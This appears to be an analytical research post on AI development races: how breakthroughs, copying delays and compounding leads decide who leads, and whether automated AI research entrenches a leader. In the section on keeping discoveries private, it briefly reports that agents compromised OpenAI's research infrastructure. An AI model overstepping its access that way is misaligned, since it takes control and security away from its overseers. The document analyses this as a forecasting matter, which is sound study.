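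Distance from the leader could still affect how hard a follower tries. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same in a two-stage race, where both firms speed up if the follower draws level. If AI developers behave this way, a follower's share of future breakthroughs will depend on how far behind it is, and a model that fixes that share in advance will probably overestimate the chances of distant followers.

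### How copying affects the search

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) combines random discovery with copying. Two firms compete in each industry. The leader moves one step further ahead at a rate *x* that depends on its research spending. The follower draws level at a rate *x* + *h*, where *x* depends on its own spending and *h* is the ease of imitation. The follower cannot leapfrog the leader, so it must catch up and then make another discovery to take the lead.

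Each time the follower catches up, the two firms spend the same amount and are equally likely to take the next lead, so catching up is a reset in the sense used here. If catching up is rare, the leader stays ahead for a long time, even though it has no lasting advantage in ability or money.

Copying also changes how hard firms search. Suppose two firms compete, neither can be more than one step ahead, and the discount rate is 10%. Suppose also that, relative to the cost of research, pulling ahead raises yearly profit by 0.2 and catching up raises it by 0.1. Without imitation, the equations of Aghion and colleagues give each firm a discovery rate of about 0.54 a year when the two are level, which is about 22% of the time. If imitation alone would let a follower catch up in a year on average, that rate falls to about 0.17, because a discovery earns extra profit for less time. But the firms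 are then level about 76% of the time. The lower discovery rate and the longer time spent level nearly offset each other, so the best technology advances about once every four years in both cases.

Aghion and colleagues found that a little imitation usually speeds up progress, but that progress falls towards zero as imitation becomes very easy. A model that speeds up copying while holding every developer's rate of discovery fixed could therefore be misleading. The firms in their model are alike, but AI developers differ greatly in compute and revenue, so assuming equal chances of a breakthrough poorly describes a race between OpenAI and Mistral.

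### Models with one draw of luck, or none

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), luck enters only once, when each team receives a random level of ability. Each team then decides how much to spend on safety, which slows it down, and the team with the best combination of ability and speed builds the first powerful AI. This is a sensible way to study whether competition makes teams careless, but it cannot show whether a lead lasts, because no team catches up, copies or discovers anything after abilities are assigned. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) classes the model among static games, in which firms make their decisions once and for all.

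In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, and only disaster is random. Both have the same top speed, so a follower can catch up only if the leader slows down. This suits their question of when firms will pause for safety, but it leaves no room for an unexpected change in who is ahead.

Gan also leaves out luck. His model of a leader that stops extends easily to a leader that keeps moving. If the leader advances by *ν* a month, the follower's research adds *a* and copying closes a share *δ* of the gap *G*, the gap changes by

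*ν* − *a* − *δG*

a month. It settles at (*ν* − *a*) / *δ*, where the leader's extra speed exactly offsets the copying. A leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research never loses its place, because copying fades to nothing as the gap closes.

In Gan's scenario, the leader is very hard to overtake. At the same level of ability and on the same date, the follower's own research would run at only about 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader could cut the share of its compute that goes to research from 50% to about 0.9% and the follower would still never pass it. At 0.5%, the follower would overtake after about 20 months if the leader also put 25% into safety research. These numbers come from a scenario about rival countries, but in any model of this kind the leader is certain to keep its place on one side of a threshold and certain to lose it on the other. An unexpected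 discovery by the follower would remove that certainty.

Changes of leader do not prove that luck is at work, though. *Leapfrogging Cycles in International Competition* (Furukawa, 2014) models two countries in which leadership can pass back and forth forever without any random events. The lagging country learns more from the leader's discoveries than the leader learns from its rival's, so if it also innovates, it can overtake the leader, and their roles reverse. If research is not profitable enough for the lagging country to innovate, it only copies and never takes the lead. Furukawa assumed that every discovery takes a fixed time, and said that random timing would have made the model too hard to solve.

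### When a follower can never pass

In *A Toy Model of the Rat Race* (2007), the physicists ben-Avraham, Majumdar and Redner describe one of the simplest random races. At each step, one of two competitors is chosen at random to move forward. The leader moves a random distance up to the current gap between them. The follower moves a random distance up to *m* times that gap, where *m* measures how well followers catch up.

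If *m* is below 1, the follower's longest possible move falls short of the leader, so the order never changes. If *m* is 2, half of the follower's moves take it past the leader. But knowing whether the order can change doesn't tell us much about the size of the gap. In a typical race, the gap grows if *m* is below about 0.60, shrinks to nothing if *m* is between 0.60 and 3.39, and grows again above 3.39, when the two keep leaping far past each other.

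The average gap between competitors can grow even while the typical gap shrinks. With *m* at 0.8, the typical gap shrinks by about 10% with each move by either competitor, while the average over all possible races grows by about 5% because the leader gets extremely far ahead in a few of them. Someone who simulated an AI race many times and reported only the average lead could wrongly conclude that leads usually grow, even though they vanish in nearly every race.

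This model's weakness for AI is that the size of every advance depends on the gap between developers. Copying works roughly this way, as in Gan's model, but being far behind does not make a developer's new method more powerful. A better model would let gains from copying depend on the gap and set the size of breakthroughs independently of it.

### A small model of breakthroughs and copying

Such a model needs only a leader, a follower and four assumptions.

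1. In ordinary times, the leader is ahead by a steady gap *G*. Gan's equation gives a reason to expect this, since the gap tends to return to its resting point. At the copying rate in his scenario, about 10.6% of the gap a month, half of any disturbance disappears in six and a half months.
2. Breakthroughs arrive by a Poisson process. The field makes one every two years on average, and the follower makes 30% of them. The follower's rate is therefore 0.15 a year and the leader's is 0.35.
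3. A breakthrough immediately raises its finder's ability by *J*, which for now is larger than *G*.
4. After a copying delay, the other developer gains the same *J*.

The gap at any moment depends on the breakthroughs that the other side has not yet copied. If the leader has *n* of these and the follower has *k*, the leader is ahead by

*G* + *J*(*n* − *k*).

With *J* larger than *G*, the follower is in front whenever it has more uncopied breakthroughs than the leader.

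The follower has a 53% chance of making at least one breakthrough in five years (1 − e^(−0.15 × 5)).

The follower is much less likely to be in front on any particular day. If copying takes five months, the follower has a 1 − e^(−0.15 × 5/12), or 6.1%, chance of having made a breakthrough in the last five months, and the leader has an e^(−0.35 × 5/12), or 86%, chance of having made none. Multiplying the two gives about 5%. If copying takes twelve months, the chances are 13.9% and 70%, which give about 10%. The follower can also lead with two uncopied breakthroughs against one, but this adds less than half a percentage point. Over five years, the follower would spend about three months in front if copying takes five months, and about six if it takes twelve.

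These delays are close to real ones. Rivals' first reasoning models came out about four to six months after o1-preview, and Anthropic took eleven and a half months to pass GPT-4. The 30% figure is only an illustration.

So a follower with a better than even chance of discovering a major method within five years may still trail for 95% of that time. Two people using this model could give opposite-sounding answers if one asks who will discover the next method and the other asks who will lead in 2031. The gap always returns to *G* once copying is complete, so the basic model produces entrenchment however lucky the follower is.

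The follower's 30% could also be split among several developers. If three followers each had 10%, each would have a 22% chance of at least one breakthrough in five years. The chance that one of them was in front on a given day would hardly change, as long as a single breakthrough could put any of them ahead of the leader.

### Smaller and less predictable jumps

That condition is hard to meet. OpenAI's o1-preview scored about six points higher on Epoch AI's index than the best earlier model. In August 2026, a six-point jump would have put Google slightly in front, but left DeepSeek just over a point behind the leader and Mistral 14 points behind.

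If a breakthrough is worth only 60% of the gap, the follower needs two uncopied breakthroughs to lead, while the leader has none. It would be ahead about 0.2% of the time if copying took five months and 0.7% if it took twelve. When the gap is somewhat larger than a typical breakthrough, the follower therefore has almost no chance of leading this way, even though it is as likely as before to discover something.

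Real breakthroughs vary in size, which softens this cliff. Suppose their sizes follow an exponential distribution, with many small ones and few very large ones, and their average size equals the gap. Each breakthrough then has a 37% (e^−1) chance of exceeding the gap. The follower would lead about 2% of the time with a five-month delay and 5% with a twelve-month delay.

A follower may prefer riskier research. If it is five points behind the leader, a project that is certain to add three points cannot put it in front. A project with a 30% chance of adding ten points has the same average gain but could put it ahead. The leader has the opposite incentive, since a safe three points keeps it ahead. Followers could therefore make a larger share of the big breakthroughs than their share of research spending, although each of their projects would be more likely to fail.

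### Leads that build on themselves

In the basic model, a developer also gains no lasting advantage from leading. But a developer with the best AI model may win customers, raise money and hire people, all of which could help it improve faster.

Suppose the gap is five points and the breakthrough is worth ten. The follower is now five points ahead. If nothing else changes, the old leader copies the method, gains ten points and is five ahead again. Suppose instead that the follower's advantage grows by a share *r* every month while it is in front. It will still be ahead after the leader's ten points arrive only if its five points have at least doubled by then. In general, with a copying delay of *c* months, it stays in front if

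(1 + *r*)ᶜ > *J* / (*J* − *G*).

The advantage has to grow by about 15% a month if copying takes five months, or 6% a month if it takes a year. A breakthrough that barely closes the gap requires much faster growth. With a jump of six points, the follower starts one point ahead and would have to multiply that lead by six, which takes growth of 43% a month for five months or 16% a month for a year.

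Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models this kind of feedback between two rival economies with artificial general intelligence. Better technology leads to wider use, which produces learning that improves the technology and income that pays for more hardware. In simulations covering thousands of combinations of uncertain assumptions, the spread of technology sometimes eroded early leads, but when the feedback passed a threshold, even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. Either self-improving AI or ordinary reinvestment could cause the second outcome.

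Sytsma also found that the follower's actions work much better while the gap is small. His model assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers and that countries can deploy it reliably, so it describes a more advanced stage than today's competition between companies.

Gan's equation shows where such a threshold might lie. Suppose the leader's speed also rises with its gap *G*, by *rG* a month. The gap still levels off if *r* is smaller than the copying rate *δ*, but grows without limit if *r* is larger. In Gan's scenario *δ* is about 10.6% a month, so the gap would level off if *r* were 6% a month but not if it were 15%.

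A lasting reversal after a five-month delay is hard to explain. If leads compounded at 15% a month, the original leader would probably have pulled too far ahead to catch before the follower found anything. A lasting reversal is more plausible after a year's delay, or if the new method itself makes leads compound faster than before. Even then, the former follower would have to use its time in front to get more compute, or the old leader's larger resources would slowly restore the old gap.

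Nobody has measured *r* for AI developers. Being first doesn't guarantee compounding, since OpenAI briefly lost first place to Google within seven months of releasing its first reasoning models. But OpenAI also raised far more money than most of its rivals, and some of that advantage may have lasted.

### How little the record says about the rate

The rate of one breakthrough every two years was an assumption. The transformer, scaling and reasoning training are the three clear paradigm shifts since 2017. Three in nine years averages one every three years, but with so few events, the true rate could be very different.

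Given three shifts in nine years, the 95% interval for the rate runs from one shift every 14½ years to about one a year. At the low end, we would expect 0.6 shifts in nine years, and the chance of seeing three or more would be 2.5%. At the high end, 0.97 shifts a year, we would expect almost nine, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be 2.5%. The table shows what rates in this range imply if the follower still makes 30% of the breakthroughs and each is larger than the gap.

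| Average rate | Chance of no shift in five years | Chance that the follower makes at least one in five years | Time in front, five-month delay | Time in front, twelve-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 14½ years | 71% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| One in three years | 19% | 39% | 4% | 8% |
| One in two years | 8% | 53% | 5% | 10% |
| About one a year | 1% | 77% | 9% | 14% |

The follower trails most of the time at every rate in the table, but its chance of discovering something depends on the rate. A forecaster could defend almost any chance between 10% and 77%.

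Even this interval is too narrow, because the count itself is uncertain. The period starts in 2017 only because the transformer came out that year, and starting a count at an event inflates the rate. Counting just the two later shifts gives a range from one every 37 years to about four every five years. If mixture-of-experts models, a borderline case, counted as a fourth shift, the range would be from about one every eight years to slightly more than one a year.

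A Poisson process with a constant rate may also be the wrong model for paradigm shifts. The rate could rise because developers now spend far more on experiments than they did in 2017, or fall because good ideas may be getting harder to find. Shifts may depend on earlier ones too, as reasoning training depended on the strong pretrained models that scaling had produced.

The share of breakthroughs made by followers is just as uncertain. Google was the leader when it developed the transformer, and OpenAI clearly had less money and fewer chips than Google when it built GPT-3. By the time of o1, OpenAI was one point behind Anthropic on Epoch AI's index, a gap too small to show which company led. If we count one of these three discoveries as a follower's, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 1% to 91%. OpenAI in 2020 also had a much richer partner, so its record may not apply to a typical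 startup.

### What modellers should report

Modelers who include random breakthroughs in an AI race should state which past events they counted as breakthroughs and give a range for the rate. Better still, they can draw a different rate for each simulated race, as Sytsma does with his uncertain assumptions. A simulation that fixes the rate at one shift every three years leaves out most of the uncertainty about the next five years.

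Modellers should give separate figures for how often followers make breakthroughs, how large those breakthroughs are relative to the leader's advantage, and how long copying takes. They should say whether these affect each other, because faster copying can reduce the reward for seeking breakthroughs and a widening gap can discourage a follower. If leads compound in the model, they should state how fast, and the rate above which a lead becomes lasting rather than temporary.

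The most useful results to report are the chance that a follower finds the next method, how long it would then lead, and the gap that remains after everyone has copied the method. A follower can have a 53% chance of a breakthrough and still lead only 5% of the time, so a report that gives only one of these figures will mislead. For the gap, a median and a range are safer than an average, which a few runaway races can distort.

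Release dates and test scores already give rough estimates of copying delays and jump sizes, and each new model adds data. But the arrival rate of paradigm shifts will stay uncertain for decades. If the field made 12 shifts in 36 years, the 95% interval would still run from one shift every six years to more than one every two years.

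## Whether automated research lets the leader find the next method first

A follower's chance of finding the next method depends on its share of the field's breakthroughs, and AI systems that do research could change that share. The developer with the best systems might use them to find the next method, then use the improved systems to find the one after that.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes, without endorsing it, the strong claim that any lead grows once AI does the research. On this view, when AI systems do most of the work, the skill of human experts no longer limits progress, so the developer with the best systems improves fastest and even a small lead becomes impossible to close. The paper quotes a prediction from an Anthropic pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for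 anyone to catch.

Automated research has not let the leader find the next method first so far, since first place changed hands repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. But people still directed nearly all AI research in that period, so this is a weak test.

Automated research can keep the leader ahead through a paradigm shift only if the leader has better automated researchers than its rivals, or more of them. These systems must speed up the discovery of new methods as much as they speed up routine improvement. The leader must also keep its discoveries private and put them to use before rivals can copy them.

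### The software feedback loop

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI company where AI systems can do all the research while the stock of chips stays the same. Better software (architectures, training methods, data and everything else except chips) would let the same chips run more automated researchers, which would improve the software further. However, each improvement is harder to find than the last.

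In their simplest example, one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. Whether the second doubling comes faster than the first depends on how many more papers it takes.

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed if they triple each time | Months taken | Papers needed if they rise by half each time | Months taken |
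|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, progress slows. If it rises by only half, progress accelerates so quickly that the model predicts infinitely many doublings within eight months, though physical limits would stop it first.

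Eth and Davidson summarise this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If *r* is 3, each takes 37% less time.

An Epoch AI study of image recognition estimated *r* at about 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, Eth and Davidson lowered their own estimate for a fixed supply to between 0.5 and 2. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

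Forethought expects this loop to concentrate power because a developer can run it with the chips and algorithms it already has. A loop that improved chips would also depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that built more chips would depend on mining, construction and energy. The software loop is also faster, since training a new leading model takes about three months while building a chip factory takes years. The developer with the most chips and the best algorithms would move fastest. If the acceleration went far enough, power could become concentrated in one country, most likely the US, or even in one company.

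But acceleration alone widens a lead in capability, not in time, as with Kokotajlo's two cars on the highway. If a follower with the same number of chips started the accelerating version of the example one month after the leader, it would be three doublings behind after seven and a quarter months, but the delay would still be one month.

A leader with more chips does gain time. If both developers started together but the leader had twice as many chips, each of its doublings would take half as long, and it would complete its tenth after 3.8 months, when the follower had completed only two. The argument for a growing lead therefore depends heavily on compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have fairly similar amounts of it, far more than most followers.

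### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI both published measures of automated research in September 2026. Anthropic's index uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

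OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

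These figures show rapid adoption, but they don't show which company has the better automated researchers, because Anthropic measures the share of work that Claude leads and OpenAI measures running time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

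Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to the work agents do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. But people have to review that code, and review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times.

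Benchmark scores might show AI progress speeding up, and one model briefly seemed to do so. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161 on the company's version of Epoch AI's index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the growth rate rose 1.86-fold if Anthropic's trend line bends at one earlier model and 4.28-fold if it bends at the next. At the faster rate, scores would have risen by about 24 more points by mid-August, but the best public model at that time scored about 162. The public scores give no sign that the jump continued, though they may understate Anthropic's progress because it had stronger models that it did not release widely.

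### Whether the loop already sustains itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how much AI would have to help with research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. They also estimate that multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index.

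Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by about 15%, so those 6.5 points would have to multiply it by about 2.7.

They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, their productivity has risen about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and Redwood Research's guess of a 1.55-fold gain would give less than 3%.

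The calculation is rough, and its result could change soon. The benefit of each extra point has probably been rising, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The calculation also covers today's mixture of human and automated research, while Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after full automation, so their estimates of *r* are compatible with today's loop being too weak to sustain itself. For now, the leader's agents speed up its research, but followers can still offset that by copying.

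A leader can also lose some access to its best system. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, compute for reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of that compute to other models, so total use hardly changed, but for a time they had to do much of their work without the company's strongest system.

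### New methods and routine improvements

Automated researchers should help most where they can check results quickly and with little compute. An agent that rewrites the code for running a model can test within minutes whether the new version is faster and gives the same answers. To test a new architecture, it may have to train models of several sizes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with tasks such as making models cheaper to run than with designing architectures.

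This could produce a burst of progress that then stalls. Suppose two processes each take half of the compute needed to build a model, and agents make one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, which is less than a twofold gain. Further work on the same process would save at most half a unit. To make further large gains, the developer would have to improve the other process or find a new method that avoids it.

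Agents still do little of the work of deciding which methods a company looks for. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks mainly test software engineering, so they provide little evidence of whether AI can come up with research ideas or choose between them.

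AI systems show some early signs of research judgement. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. In an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But choosing well between existing options is easier than inventing a method like the transformer, and neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's figures include the number of new methods that agents have found.

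### The leader's chance of being first

If automation does help a leader find new methods, the leader's chance of finding the next one first is its share of the field's total discovery rate. A leader with three times the rate of its only rival has a chance of 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. Against four such rivals, its chance is 3 / (3 + 4), or 43%, so one of them will probably be first. The leader would need 12 times each rival's rate to get back to 75%.

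If automation doubles every developer's rate of discovery, each one's chance of finding the next method first stays the same, and the method arrives sooner. Automation improves the leader's chance only if it speeds up the leader more than its rivals, and the leader's advantage in discovery is likely to be smaller than its advantage in agent quality.

For example, suppose that all developers start out finding methods at the same rate, with half of their time going on thinking and programming and the other half on waiting for experiments. If the leader's agents do the thinking and programming ten times as fast, its search takes 55% as long, so it finds methods 1.8 times as fast as before. If a rival's agents do that work three times as fast, the rival finds methods 1.5 times as fast as before. The leader's advantage of more than threefold in automation therefore gives it a 1.2-fold advantage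 in discovery. It has a 55% chance of beating that rival to the next method, and a 23% chance of beating four such rivals.

A developer with little compute would be at a much greater disadvantage, because it would also wait longer for experiments. Automation could therefore leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with similar chances of finding the next method first while lowering a startup's chances.

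### Keeping a discovery private and using it in time

Automation could help a leader keep a method secret. Methods often spread when researchers change employers, and Chan and colleagues note that companies might employ fewer human researchers if AI did more of the work. Fewer people could then take the method to a rival. But agents also create security problems. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

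Automated researchers could also help rivals copy a method. Anthropic reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data about 20% of the time, and that 15 months later they had almost mastered this test. Rebuilding a secret method without its code is much harder, but a rival that knows the method works could have thousands of agents try different versions of it.

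The value of a head start depends on the pace of progress. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and guess that full automation could at first shorten this to a month or two. Rivals took roughly five months to respond to o1. At today's pace, a rival that far behind trails by less than one doubling, but if efficiency doubled every month, it would trail by five doublings, or 32-fold. The strong claim therefore holds only if progress becomes several times faster and copying does not speed up as much.

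### Buying the leader's researchers

Rivals may not need to match the leader's automated researchers if they can buy access to them. In July 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. OpenAI launched that model the same month.

A startup that had raised $2 billion could afford to use agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day at the prices customers pay. At that rate, 100 researchers would cost about $15 million over 250 working days. If they all used $7,000 a day, as OpenAI's heaviest users do, the bill would be $175 million.

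But the leader can use a new model in its own research before selling it, and can limit who gets it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It also pays only what the model costs to run. Rivals would then be working with older or more expensive models, though the leader would give up revenue for as long as it held the new one back. With OpenAI, Anthropic and Google so close in capability, a rival refused by one could often buy a similar model from another.

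### Experiments still need chips

Automated researchers may produce more ideas than a company has chips to test. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this problem with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 10, better algorithms raise capability until *A* reaches 10 and *C* reaches 100. After that, even a brilliant new algorithm adds nothing until the developer has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the world works exactly like this, but they accept evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs.

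Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They add that automated researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers could also, they argue, work on improvements that need little compute, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

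These replies are reasonable for routine improvements but weaker for a new method, because some methods look poor in small tests. The need for chips weakens one part of the strong claim by making runaway progress less likely, but it supports the other by helping a leader with many chips stay ahead of a startup, even one with equally good agents.

### Ideas from outside the current method

Automated researchers may also fail to find a method that differs greatly from the one that produced them. Developers train them on existing research and on tasks whose results a program can check. Cunningham and colleagues think such agents could make steady progress on benchmarks but be worse at making major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. World models would be a hard case because their value may depend on slow and messy tests in the physical world.

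In reply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an agent trying to raise benchmark scores might come across a much better way of learning. Forethought argues that a shortage of chips would push a large pool of automated researchers to look for a paradigm that needs fewer experiments. These researchers might even design models explicitly instead of training them. Both are possible, but there is little evidence for either yet.

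If the leading developers' agents do share this weakness, a company with an unusual idea would face less competition. Thousands of agents running on a few similar models may keep proposing similar methods, and a rival that bought access to those models would have the same weakness. A startup such as Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs could then find the next method with far fewer agents, though the incumbents could still have their agents copy it.
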